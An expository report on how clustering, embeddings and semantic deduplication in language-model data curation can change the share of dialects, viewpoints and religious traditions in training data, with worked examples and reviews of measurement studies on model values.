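# How clustering-based data curation shapes whose values a model absorbs

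## From web pages to training data, and from training data to a model's values

Data curation turns text collected from the web into training data for a language model. Most of the work is removing spam, duplicates, pages in unwanted languages, and pages that score low on some measure of quality. Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to train on. Many of these steps now use clustering, in which a program groups similar documents so that developers can thin out some groups and give others more weight. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) lists clustering among the methods for both deduplication and filtering.

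Developers usually curate training data to get better test scores with less computing. But curation steps measure wording, subject and format, which differ between pages written by different people. A step can therefore unintentionally lower the share of a dialect, a political view or a religious tradition. It is harder to establish whether the finished model then answers moral and political questions differently.

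### One page through the pipeline

A hypothetical post on an Atlanta church's website argues from Leviticus for a legal cap on payday loan interest. It is written partly in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives enough detail to follow such a post from web crawl to model.

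The post enters the training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo developers took 104 of its snapshots, containing 252.6 billion documents. They dropped sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, then pages that were too short or too long, or that had too many symbols or too much repeated text. The repetition filter could remove a sermon with a refrain. They then used a small classifier to predict the language of each remaining page and kept only those classified as English.

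The developers then removed duplicates. They first removed exact copies by comparing fingerprints computed from the text, then near-copies using MinHash, which estimates how much wording two pages share. They kept the page with the latest crawl date from each group of near-copies. If a second church had reposted the Atlanta text under its own header, they would have removed one of the two versions. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across the collection.

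| Step in the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left | Kept from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 252.6 billion | |
| Rules and English identification | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 33% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 77% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 99% |
| Sampling by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | 33% |

The developers used two more classifiers to prepare for the last step. One assigned each page to one of 24 topics, and the other, a quality filter, gave it a score meant to measure its value for training. They then ranked the pages within each topic by score and divided them into 20 tiers, so the Atlanta post was ranked only against pages on its own topic. The scores determined which pages represented a topic in the training data, and a separate decision, the domain mixture, determined how much of the data that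 topic made up.

To find the domain mixture, the developers trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. The winning mixture gave science, mathematics and software a much larger share than they have on the web, which left less for other topics. When the developers used tests that emphasised other skills, they got different mixtures. Within a topic, the best pages could appear up to seven times, and in the report's illustration the bottom 40% do not appear.

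Training also has stages. In pretraining, Olmo 3 learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 5.9 trillion tokens. It was trained on another 100 billion tokens after that, with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering text. Post-training then shaped how the model responds to users, through example answers, comparisons of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

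Other developers arrange the steps differently, and their settings can greatly change how much text is kept. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the Chinese company Meituan. Conventional cleaning rules would have kept 12.7 billion of the team's 39.1 billion documents. The team deleted five rules, loosened three, and exempted mathematics, science and code from the rules, which left 34.2 billion. They made these changes to keep formulas and technical lists, but the result also shows how much discretion developers have when they clean data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to the definition of quality filters as one place where developers' own values get into a model.

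### Embeddings, cosine similarity and k-means

MinHash compares documents by wording, so developers use embeddings to compare them by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a document, and documents the model treats as similar get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but a simplified version with two might give one bread recipe (0.9, 0.1), another (0.8, 0.2), and a guide to income tax (0.1, 0.9).

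Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings point the same way. Multiply the lists number by number, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The two recipes score 0.99 against each other, and the first recipe scores 0.22 against the tax guide. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Semantic deduplication removes a document if its embedding is nearly the same as that of a document already kept, typically using a cut-off of 0.95. Li and colleagues warn that the same cut-off corresponds to quite different degrees of similarity under different embedding models.

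A cluster is a group of documents whose embeddings are close together. Developers usually find clusters with the k-means algorithm. The developer picks a number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the documents. It assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. With k = 2 and a second tax guide at (0.2, 0.8), the centres settle at (0.85, 0.15) among the recipes and (0.15, 0.85) among the tax guides.

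If we add a history of bread taxes at (0.5, 0.6), k-means groups it with the tax guides because it is somewhat nearer the tax centre. K-means assigns every document to a cluster, even if it fits none of them well, so a kind of writing too rare to get its own centre is grouped with other kinds. Li and colleagues used about 49,000 clusters for their 6.4 billion documents, an average of about 130,000 documents each.

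### How a group's share changes

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) treats curation as a series of functions, each applied to the output of the one before. Each function scores documents, and the scores determine whether each document is dropped, kept once, or repeated. This makes the effect on any group of documents easy to calculate.

Let $p_g$ be the share of group g before a step, and let $r_g$ be its retention rate, the fraction of its documents that survive. Its new share is

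$$p_g' = \frac{p_g r_g}{\sum_h p_h r_h}$$

where the sum runs over all groups. Take a million documents, of which 50,000 (5%) belong to a minority group. A filter keeps 4% of the minority's documents and 12% of everyone else's. That leaves 2,000 documents beside 114,000, and the group's share has fallen from 5% to 1.7%.

Removing text changes each group's share of the data only if groups lose text at different rates. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports a pipeline for European Portuguese that began with 5.39 billion archived records and had 148 million documents after deduplication, under 3%. That figure alone doesn't show whether any group of Portuguese writers lost share to another. *AboutMe* (2024) did find unequal rates. It applied ten quality and English-identification filters from earlier language-model projects to websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, and the filters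 removed the text of different occupations and social roles at different rates.

The effects of successive steps multiply. If each of three steps keeps the minority's documents at four-fifths of the majority's rate, the minority's share drops from 5% to 2.6%, even though each step might look tolerable when audited alone. Each rate has to be measured on the documents that reach that step. Pages that survive one filter may also score highly on the next, and in that case multiplying rates measured separately on the raw crawl would exaggerate the loss.

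Li and colleagues argue that pipelines which reuse one quality signal at every stage compound the same bias. Their own pipeline, built to avoid this, kept documents spread almost as evenly over 26 broad topics. Entropy, a measure of that evenness, fell from 4.42 bits after the rules were applied to 4.30 at the end, compared with 3.73 for FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected for educational content. This is decent evidence about topics, but the measure would not show a change in who is writing within each one.

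A later step can also raise the minority share again. Repeating each of the 2,000 surviving minority documents three times would bring the share back to 5%, but the other 48,000 would still be missing, along with anything found only in them.

### Represented compared with what?

The formula needs a starting share, and the choice of that share can determine the conclusion. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces how "representative" has meant typical, proportionate to a population, or inclusive of its variety. Suppose that speakers of a dialect make up 10% of a country but write 2% of its crawled pages and 1% of the pages left after curation. Curation halved their share of the pages, but most of the gap between that share and their share of the population existed before curation began. The curated data still includes the dialect,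 which is enough if the only test is whether it is present at all.

The crawl is the right baseline for judging what curation did, since curation cannot be responsible for text that nobody posted. But a group's share of the crawl may depend heavily on whether exact copies count, because removing them in the Meituan pipeline reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

The population is a more natural standard for dialect than for opinions. With dialect, the worry is that a model will serve some speakers worse than others. Few people want a model to weigh every claim by how many people believe it, so for opinions it is often more sensible to look at the range of views, meaning whether each serious position appears with its arguments.

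### Dialect, viewpoint and moral tradition

The Atlanta post has three properties that curation could affect separately. Its dialect is how the author says things. Its viewpoint is the author's claim that the law should cap interest. Its moral tradition is the body of norms behind that claim, here a Christian reading of scripture. A secular economist and a Muslim jurist could support the same cap for other reasons, and another Baptist could oppose it. An editor could put the post into standard English without changing the claim or the scripture.

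So a corpus could keep its balance of opinion on lending but lose most of the AAL in which some people express those opinions, or lose the religious arguments for them. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a dialect by the social background of the people who produce it and a register by the situation in which they write, such as an essay or a chat. A filter that discards chatty forum posts selects by register, but if speakers of some dialect write mostly on forums, it also removes their dialect.

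### How researchers measure a model's values

In this report, a model's values are the consistent pattern in its answers and choices on moral, political and cultural questions, because the evidence doesn't support a stronger definition. To measure them, researchers often ask a model survey questions written for people and compare its answers with national averages. They most often use questions from the World Values Survey. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the survey has run seven waves of interviews in more than a hundred countries since 1981, on subjects including religion, family and democracy.

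The results depend heavily on how the model generates its answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, rescaled answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between model and country as the mean squared difference. Among the countries compared, Germany and Iran were furthest apart, at 0.069. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, with random sampling, it came within 0.022 of the United States, about as close as one Western country is to another. When the same model always produced its most probable next word, the distance was 0.188.

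Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models on ten such questions. For each model and question, they added the spread of answers over repeated runs to the spread over rewordings of the prompt, then divided the sum by the spread between models. In 49 of 117 cases the result was above 1, meaning that noise exceeded the differences between models. Every model that answered enough questions still landed on the side of the map that represents self-expression over survival, where earlier work had also placed such models, but exact positions were unreliable. Changing only the prompt's tone moved one model by 2.4 map units, a distance comparable to that between countries.

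Other formats also have problems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict agreement on others. Forcing a model to pick an option also changes its answers, and the studies that *GYROval* (2026) reviews disagree about the direction of the change. Pairwise choices, which had seemed more robust, vary with context too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) embedded them in tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. This shifted the rates at which models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, by a median factor of 2.47.

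One way to deal with all this is to ask the same question many times. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare. They wrote each statement in six versions, paired each version with twelve different instructions, and ran every combination thirty times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The average gives the model's stance on a policy, from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support, and a model that gives mixed answers scores near 0.

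The comparison that matters in a study of curation is between two models trained on different data. Asking both the same questions in the same words cancels only part of the error, because wording affects some models more than others. The same change in tone moved one of Nguyen and Ahmad's models by 2.4 units and another by 0.1.

### Three links

The claim that curation shapes a model's values is a chain of three links:

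1. Curation changes the composition of the training data.
2. The change in composition changes the model.
3. The change in the model survives post-training.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A filter might cut a dialect's share by two-thirds and still leave enough text for a large model to learn it. A shift in political stance might appear after pretraining and disappear once the developers train the model to answer evenly. Each link also needs different evidence. For the first, it is enough to count a group's documents before and after filtering, provided someone can recognise the group. The second requires two models that differ only in their data, which is expensive. The third requires testing both models again after the same post-training.

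Ceron and colleagues come closest to examining the whole chain in one study. They compared the balance of supporting and opposing documents on eight policy issues with the stances of the models trained on them, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Most models already showed this match before post-training, although models at that stage follow instructions poorly and gave weaker, less consistent answers. They caution that the correlation does not show that changing the data would change the model. The pretraining corpora were also so similar in stance, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would probably have matched another model's corpus nearly as well as its own.

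## What text embeddings group together: topic, style and opinion

Balancing a corpus by cluster protects only the groups that form their own clusters. If pages in AAL had embeddings close to one another and far from the rest, a developer could keep their share steady. But if they are scattered among other pages on the same subjects, the share of AAL can fall while every cluster keeps its size. The same holds for opinions and religious traditions, so what balancing protects depends on which differences between documents affect the embeddings strongly enough for k-means to separate them.

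### Topic and format

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, tested this for web pages' topic (their subject) and format (their style and purpose, such as tutorial, academic paper or discussion forum). They had a large language model label sample pages using 24 topics and 24 formats, then trained two small classifiers on those labels and applied them to 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. Separately, they embedded the same pages and ran k-means with 24 clusters.

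To compare the clusters with the labels they used normalized mutual information (NMI):

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C;T) = \frac{2\,I(C;T)}{H(C)+H(T)}$$

Here C is a page's cluster and T is its topic. H is again entropy, which measures how hard a page's group is to guess and is higher when pages are spread more evenly over the groups. I is mutual information, or how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the topic. NMI is 0 if the clusters carry no information about topic and 1 if the two groupings match exactly. Suppose a corpus is half recipes and half tax guides, and one cluster is 90% recipes while the other is 90% tax guides. The cluster and topic entropies are each 1 bit, and knowing the cluster removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the topic, so NMI is 0.53.

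The clusters matched topic with an NMI of 0.46 and format with an NMI of only 0.13. In the recipes-and-taxes case, k-means would get those scores by sorting about 88% and 71% of pages correctly, compared with 50% for random sorting. Even the 0.13 may partly reflect topic, because the topic and format labels overlap slightly, with an NMI of 0.10 (software pages, for instance, are often documentation). Raising the number of clusters to 576 changed the results by no more than 0.03, so a developer can't get clusters that reflect format just by using more of them.

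The limitation comes partly from k-means. The format classifier started from the same embedding model that Wettig and colleagues used for clustering, and it learned to distinguish formats once it had labelled examples. K-means has no labels, so it groups texts by whichever differences are largest. Reweighting these clusters still improved benchmark scores, so developers would not have noticed the problem from their usual tests.

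### Why opponents end up together

In *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) define a stance as a position towards a particular target, such as a policy, and an ideology as a stable system of ideas that a group applies across targets. A post for a cap on payday loan interest and a post against it have opposite stances, but both will mention lenders, borrowers, interest and debt. A post for the cap and a post for free school meals may come from the same ideology but share almost no nouns.

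Embedding models mostly learn from tasks such as search, which reward placing texts close together if they discuss the same subject or answer the same question. Both sides of the lending debate are good results for a search about payday loans. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, describe the consequence by splitting an embedding into two parts at right angles to each other. One part carries opinion on the issue, and the other carries everything else, including subject, wording and style. For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity is then a plain sum:

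$$\cos(a,b) = s_{\text{opinion}}(a,b) + s_{\text{rest}}(a,b)$$

Texts by two opponents who write about the same issue in similar words differ in opinion but are similar in topic and style. If topic and style contribute much more than opinion to the similarity between embeddings, the two texts end up close together.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments on one side of it. With Instructor-XL, 41.1% of the arguments retrieved in one test set were about the right claim but took the wrong side, while only 2.7% took the requested side on the wrong claim. The strongest of the three models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, still returned arguments for the wrong side 33.5% of the time. Clustering pipelines do not normally give embedding models this kind of instruction.

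Embeddings show the same weakness with negation in single sentences. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Among pairs rated very dissimilar, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 99.27% of cases, averaged over the models. That is defensible, since a negated sentence such as "the horse is not white" is still about the horse. But even among pairs rated roughly equivalent, the negation was closer in about half of cases (51.57%).

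Blair and colleagues ran the hardest test, on political opinions. They took statements by participants in online deliberations and had a language model rewrite each one twice. One version kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. One original statement argued that "it" (abortion, judging by the surveys involved) should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Its similarity score was 0.87 with the reversed version and 0.82 with the agreeing one. Across 875 such sets, the embedding model sentence-T5-XL placed the agreeing version closer to the original 48.3% of the time, which is about chance. The figure for the widely used BGE-large was 6.3%.

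This test exaggerates the problem, because real opponents rarely copy each other's sentences. Blair and colleagues also used 1.46 million comparisons from real votes and ratings to test whether the same models placed a participant's own text closer to a statement the participant liked more than to one they liked less. The models did so in 58% to 65% of comparisons. People who agree often choose the same words, and some terms, such as "pro-life", are enough to identify a side. Embeddings therefore capture opinion only weakly, and mostly when it shows in vocabulary.

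Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, found that embeddings reflect opinion slightly, beyond what shared words explain. They wrote 3,723 pairs of left- and right-leaning questions about the same news stories, with both questions in a pair framed around the same concern, such as fairness or economic cost. They then searched a news collection with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles on each story. All five embedding-based search systems favoured articles that shared the question's lean, and most of the gap remained after the team adjusted for differences in vocabulary. So within a topic, texts from one side may sit slightly closer together. Differences in subject are much larger, so it is doubtful that k-means would separate the two sides when it divides a whole web crawl.

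### Recovering opinion with a different embedding

Several teams have adapted ordinary embeddings to respond to viewpoint. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the change.

| Method | Test | Ordinary embedding | Viewpoint-aware embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues, retrained model | Rewritten statements | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| Blair and colleagues, retrained model | Real votes and ratings | 65.2% | 68.6% |
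| Blair and colleagues, projection fitted to each dataset | Real votes and ratings | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| PRISM | Political lean, NewsSpectrum articles | 48.4% | 86.1% |
| PRISM | Political lean, BigNews articles | 69.0% | 73.5% |

Blair and colleagues retrained sentence-T5-XL on artificial sets of statements like those in their test, which taught it to give wording less weight. The retrained model improved greatly on rewritten statements but only a little on real votes. Their other method left the model unchanged and used some of the participants' votes in each dataset to fit a projection, a formula that compresses each embedding into 20 numbers chosen to predict agreement. This did much better on real votes, and it overtook the retrained model with about 50 labelled comparisons. The original embeddings evidently already contained the opinion, but in a small part that has to be located for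 each issue.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, clustered news articles with k-means and looked for clusters in which the outlets' political ratings varied widely, which they took as a sign of a controversial topic. A language model then described the left-wing and right-wing positions on each topic. Each number in the resulting embedding stands for one topic. It is positive if an article matches the right-wing description better, negative if it matches the left-wing one better, and zero if the topic is not among the most relevant to the article. The method can find controversial topics this way only because ordinary clusters mix articles from left-wing and right-wing outlets.

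PRISM's scores should be read with some caution because each article carries the rating of its outlet, so a model can score higher by recognising a newspaper's habits instead of an argument. PRISM's gain was also far smaller on BigNews than on NewsSpectrum. The team tested only English-language news from American media and acknowledges that the method may still confuse topic with stance.

Making an embedding more sensitive to opinion can make it worse at distinguishing topics. When Sparacino and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-8B to distinguish stances, its wrong-side errors on one test set fell from 39.7% to 2%, but on another set the share of arguments about the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Training on more varied examples partly restored that model's accuracy on topic, but in Instructor-XL it brought back many of the wrong-side errors.

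So embeddings can be made to capture stance, but someone has to decide which disputes count, collect labels or votes on them, and accept that the embeddings will do somewhat worse at something else. These experiments covered search, voting and news classification, so they don't show how such an embedding would perform on billions of web pages, most of which express no stance.

### Dialect

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) directly tested how similar the embeddings of a text are across dialects, though not how they cluster. It used EmbeddingGemma, the model Li and colleagues chose for semantic deduplication at Meituan. Tweets in AAL had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to rewrites of the same tweets in standard American English. When a rule-based program produced the dialect version, similarity was above 0.98 for all five dialects tested, including Appalachian and Indian English. Unrelated texts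 averaged 0.41.

With gaps like these, k-means would very probably put an AAL text and its standard-English version in the same cluster. That is useful for grouping texts by meaning, but it means a developer could not rely on the clusters to notice AAL disappearing. Real AAL pages differ from other pages in subject as well as grammar, so some might still gather in particular clusters, but because of their subject. No one has yet compared web-page clusters with dialect labels, as Wettig and colleagues did with topic and format labels.

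Embeddings contain some information about dialect. Tang and colleagues could identify dialect with a simple classifier trained on question embeddings. They also rewrote 4,999 health questions with features of AAL and searched for the doctor's original answer among 112,165 replies. Every system ranked the right answer lower for the AAL versions, and real questions with AAL features showed a gap in the same direction. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that AI agents that search email perform worse across English dialects, though it tested them with dialect features as dense as they ever occur.

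Spelling probably accounts for part of this. In *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (2024), German queries retrieved relevant dialect documents less successfully when those documents contained dialect spellings. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) used older embeddings and small sets of example posts to tell dialects apart in tweets, with moderate success. Dialect is easier to detect in short, informal posts because unusual spellings make up so much of the text.

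Two texts with nearly the same embedding can still have different effects in training. Yang took reasoning problems written in both AAL and standard English and computed each version's gradient, the direction in which training on that text would push a language model's parameters. The gradients for the two versions of a problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. A developer who discards the AAL version as redundant therefore loses text from which the model would have learned something different.

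### Religious texts

Religious traditions look easier to separate, at least in their own scriptures and myths. *MythoSemantic* (Ganziuk, Humonen and colleagues, 2026) split 28 books from 22 traditions, all in English translation, into 25,671 overlapping fragments. K-means clusters matched the tradition labels with an NMI of 0.65, a closer match than clusters had with topics in the web corpus. Other clustering methods scored higher, up to 0.92, although the best left 13% of fragments unassigned.

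Much of this may come from grouping fragments by book. With 28 books for 22 traditions, at least 16 traditions are represented by a single book, so a cluster that captures one translator's prose or one set of characters also appears to capture a tradition. The fragments also overlap, which makes those from the same book easier to group because neighbours share text.

Christianity and Islam were the second-closest of 231 pairs of traditions, after Greek and Roman mythology. They were the closest pair when Ganziuk and colleagues compared only vocabulary, or only proper names. A coarse clustering could easily put the two in one group, and balancing that group against others would not protect whichever of the two had less text. Scripture is the simple case because its topic is religion. The Atlanta church's post is about payday loans, so its embedding probably lies nearer to secular posts on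 lending than to Leviticus, though none of these experiments tested religious arguments about everyday policy.

### The same threshold under different models

Cao reports how similar several models rate the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" to a close paraphrase and to its negation. With a cut-off of 0.95, three of the models would lead to three different decisions, which supports the warning by Li and colleagues about cut-offs.

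| Embedding model | Similarity to paraphrase | Similarity to negation | Treated as a repeat at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | Neither |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | The negation only |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Both |

The second row is the worrying one because the pipeline would keep the restatement and delete the contradiction. Whole pages that disagree usually differ by more than a "not", so this should happen less often with full documents.

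The models' scores also fall in different parts of the scale. For sentence pairs that people judged very dissimilar, most of Cao's models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 family gave scores between 0.6 and 1. A score of 0.7 for such pairs is near the top of the range for most models but near the bottom for E5.

When Li and colleagues were choosing an embedding model for their pipeline, they had GPT-4o judge whether pairs of documents were duplicates, in narrow bands of similarity from 0.90 to 1.00, under four candidate models. With jina-v3, more than 40% of apparent duplicates in the high bands were false. EmbeddingGemma separated real from false duplicates best, yet 54.5% of the pairs that scored between 0.95 and 0.96 in their pipeline were not duplicates. Two developers who report a cut-off of 0.95 may therefore have removed quite different text, and an audit of one corpus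 is weak evidence about the other.

### Three documents

A crawl might contain one post supporting the payday loan cap, one opposing it, and one supporting free school meals. A simplified embedding could represent each post with three numbers, one for lending, one for school meals, and one for whether the author supports or opposes the policy under discussion.

| Post | Lending | School meals | Support |
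|---|---|---|---|
| For the loan cap | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Against the loan cap | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| For free school meals | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The two lending posts have a cosine similarity of 0.91, while the two supportive posts have a similarity of 0.26. With two clusters, k-means groups the two lending posts, which take opposing views, and leaves the school-meals post by itself. Semantic deduplication with a threshold of 0.95 keeps all three posts. If the model gave support half as much weight (0.1 and −0.1), the lending posts would have a similarity of 0.98 and deduplication would remove one of them. Multiplying the last number in each original embedding by ten gives a crude version of a viewpoint-aware embedding. The supportive posts then have a similarity of 0.87, the lending posts have a similarity of −0.66, and the clusters follow support instead of subject.

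Now suppose the lending cluster holds 900 posts supporting the cap and 100 opposing it. A developer who halves the cluster by random sampling keeps about 450 and 50, so about 10% of the posts still oppose the cap. If the developer instead keeps the 500 posts with the highest quality scores, that share could fall to 2% or rise to 20%.

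## Semantic deduplication: whose text counts as a repeat

Deduplication removes a document because it resembles others, regardless of its merits. A group of writers' share of the dataset therefore rises or falls depending on how often their texts repeat one another, compared with everyone else's. Most people would agree that exact copies and the near-copies found by MinHash are repeats. Semantic deduplication also removes documents that merely have similar embeddings. Embeddings only weakly reflect stance, so this method can treat a reply as a repeat of the post it answers.

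### The SemDeDup procedure

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced a method that NVIDIA now documents as a ready-made step for preparing text. They wanted to train models on less data without losing accuracy, and they tried the method on 440 million captioned web images from a collection called LAION and on C4, a partly cleaned corpus of web text. It has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every document or image with an existing model. For text, they used a small language model with 125 million parameters.
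2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means. They used 50,000 clusters for the images and 11,000 for the text.
3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Treat a pair as duplicates if its similarity is above 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number that the developer chooses.
5. Keep one member of each group of duplicates and delete the rest.

Clustering reduces the computation needed to find duplicates. Comparing every image with every other would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, while comparing images only within their clusters takes about 4.6 × 10¹². The method misses duplicates that k-means has put in different clusters, but Abbas and colleagues estimate that it catches around nine in ten.

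Their pseudo-code deletes more than step 5 suggests. It sorts a cluster's documents by distance from the centre, farthest first, and deletes any document that is too similar to an earlier one, even if it also deletes the earlier one. Suppose post 2 is too similar to post 1, and post 3 is too similar to post 2 but not to post 1. The code keeps post 1 and deletes the other two, even though no remaining post resembles post 3. If a series of posts moves gradually from supporting a loan cap to doubting it, the code could delete all but the post at one end.

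### How similar is too similar

Abbas and colleagues set the threshold ε according to how much data they wanted to keep, not a definition of a duplicate. They tried two values on a tenth of the clusters and interpolated to find the one that would give the target size. On the LAION images, this produced very different thresholds.

| Share of images kept | ε | Similarity that makes two images duplicates |
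|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.00095 | above 0.999 |
| 63% | 0.07 | above 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.124 | above 0.876 |
| 20% | 0.26 | above 0.74 |

If the same thresholds applied to text, whether two posts on opposite sides of the lending debate both survive could depend on how much data the developer keeps. If their similarity were 0.91, both would survive when the developer keeps 63% of the data, but one would be removed when the developer keeps 50%.

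Much of what the method removes is no loss to anyone. One image cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. In C4, a strict threshold caught placeholder pages that differed only in a person's name, and a looser one caught advertisements for Nike shoes that shared no template. Abbas and colleagues measured the effect on language models with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Small models trained on 80% of the C4 sample did about as well as models trained on the 96% that a wording-based method had left. When they kept only 20%, perplexity on C4 rose from 39 to 67, while random deletion raised it to 87. They did not analyze the deleted text by author, dialect or opinion.

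At looser thresholds, the method also deletes many documents that are not repeats. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check pairs of documents, and it classified 85% of pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 0.92 as non-duplicates. Even between 0.99 and 1.00, it classified 37.5% as non-duplicates. GPT-4o's classifications are debatable too, but error rates this high mean a single threshold deletes a good deal of distinct text.

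Their remedy was a points system. A match above 0.99 adds 8 points to a document's score, weaker matches add fewer, down to 2, and the document is removed only if its total passes 10, so a single match is never enough. This cut the false duplicates in the top band from 37.5% to 28%. It should protect a rebuttal that reuses the wording of a single article, since it has only one close match. It gives much less protection to a statement that hundreds of people have adapted and reposted.

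### Nine hundred posts and one hundred

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 posts about payday lending support a cap on interest (view A) and 100 oppose it (view B). Suppose also, for now, that the embedding model separates the two views well enough that deduplication only merges posts on the same side.

Suppose the A posts are 90 articles that each appear on ten websites, while the B posts are all different. Deduplication leaves 90 A posts and 100 B posts, and B's share rises from 10% to 53%. Now suppose A's supporters wrote 900 different posts, while B's posts are five form letters that campaigners posted twenty times each with small changes. Deduplication leaves 900 A posts and five B posts, and B's share falls to 0.6%.

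| | A posts left | B posts left | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| A is 90 articles copied ten times | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| B is five texts copied twenty times | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |

The procedure is the same in both cases, and nobody has singled out a view. The retention rates differ because the two sides publish differently. News agencies sell one article to many outlets, advocacy groups hand out model letters, and many religious communities repeat set prayers and creeds. People who write long personal posts rarely produce near-copies.

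Whether the result is fair depends on why the text was copied. If one company put 90 articles on ten of its own sites, the 900 pages exaggerated its side, and deduplication has corrected that. If a hundred people each signed and posted a form letter, they repeated the text to show how many of them agreed, and deduplication has erased that evidence. B has lost little of its range of arguments, because the five letters probably contain every argument that the hundred did, but those arguments would appear much less often in the training data.

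### Which copy survives

Now suppose the embeddings don't reflect stance at all. The 1,000 posts fall into 100 groups of ten near-duplicates, and each group has nine A posts and one B post about the same point, such as what happens to borrowers when lenders leave a state. Deduplication keeps one post from each group, so B's share of the remaining 100 depends entirely on which posts are kept.

| Survivor rule | Assumption about B posts | B's share afterwards |
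|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 10% |
| Farthest from the cluster centre | Their wording is more unusual | 100% |
| Nearest to the cluster centre | Their wording is more unusual | 0% |
| Highest quality score | The scorer likes their style less | 0% |

Random choice preserves B's share on average, although with only 100 groups the share could range by chance from about 4% to 16%. The other rules select on a trait that correlates with the view, such as informal spelling or length. The table shows extremes because it assumes that every B post differs from its neighbours in the same way. If the tendency were weaker and the B post survived in one group out of five, B would end up at 20%.

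SemDeDup normally keeps the document farthest from the centre. Abbas and colleagues compared this with keeping a random document or the nearest one by training three image models on 40% of the LAION data. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was 66.90%, 66.90% and 66.73%. They reasonably called the difference negligible, but a developer who checks only benchmark scores therefore has no reason to prefer one rule, even if the rules keep documents from very different people.

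Other developers have chosen which copy to keep based on their own purposes. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version of SemDeDup for video that keeps the copy with the highest resolution. It removed about 30% of the training data. Keeping the sharpest copy is sensible for video quality, but where the duplicates are different recordings of similar scenes, it would favour people with better cameras. Olmo 3's rule for near-copies keeps the most recently crawled page, which favours sites that are still online.

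### Removing typical documents too

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) added a second round of deletion. They first ran SemDeDup on web text and kept 75% of the documents. They then clustered the remaining documents and deleted those closest to their cluster centres, on the theory that a model learns less from typical examples than from unusual ones. Their best configuration kept 25% of the original documents, so the second round removed two-thirds of what SemDeDup had left.

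The second clustering matters because duplicates distort the first one. Tirumala and colleagues found whole clusters of near-identical advertisements, which took up centres that k-means could have used for other text. Removing the duplicates before clustering again gave better models. It may also help rare kinds of writing get their own clusters, though the team did not look for this.

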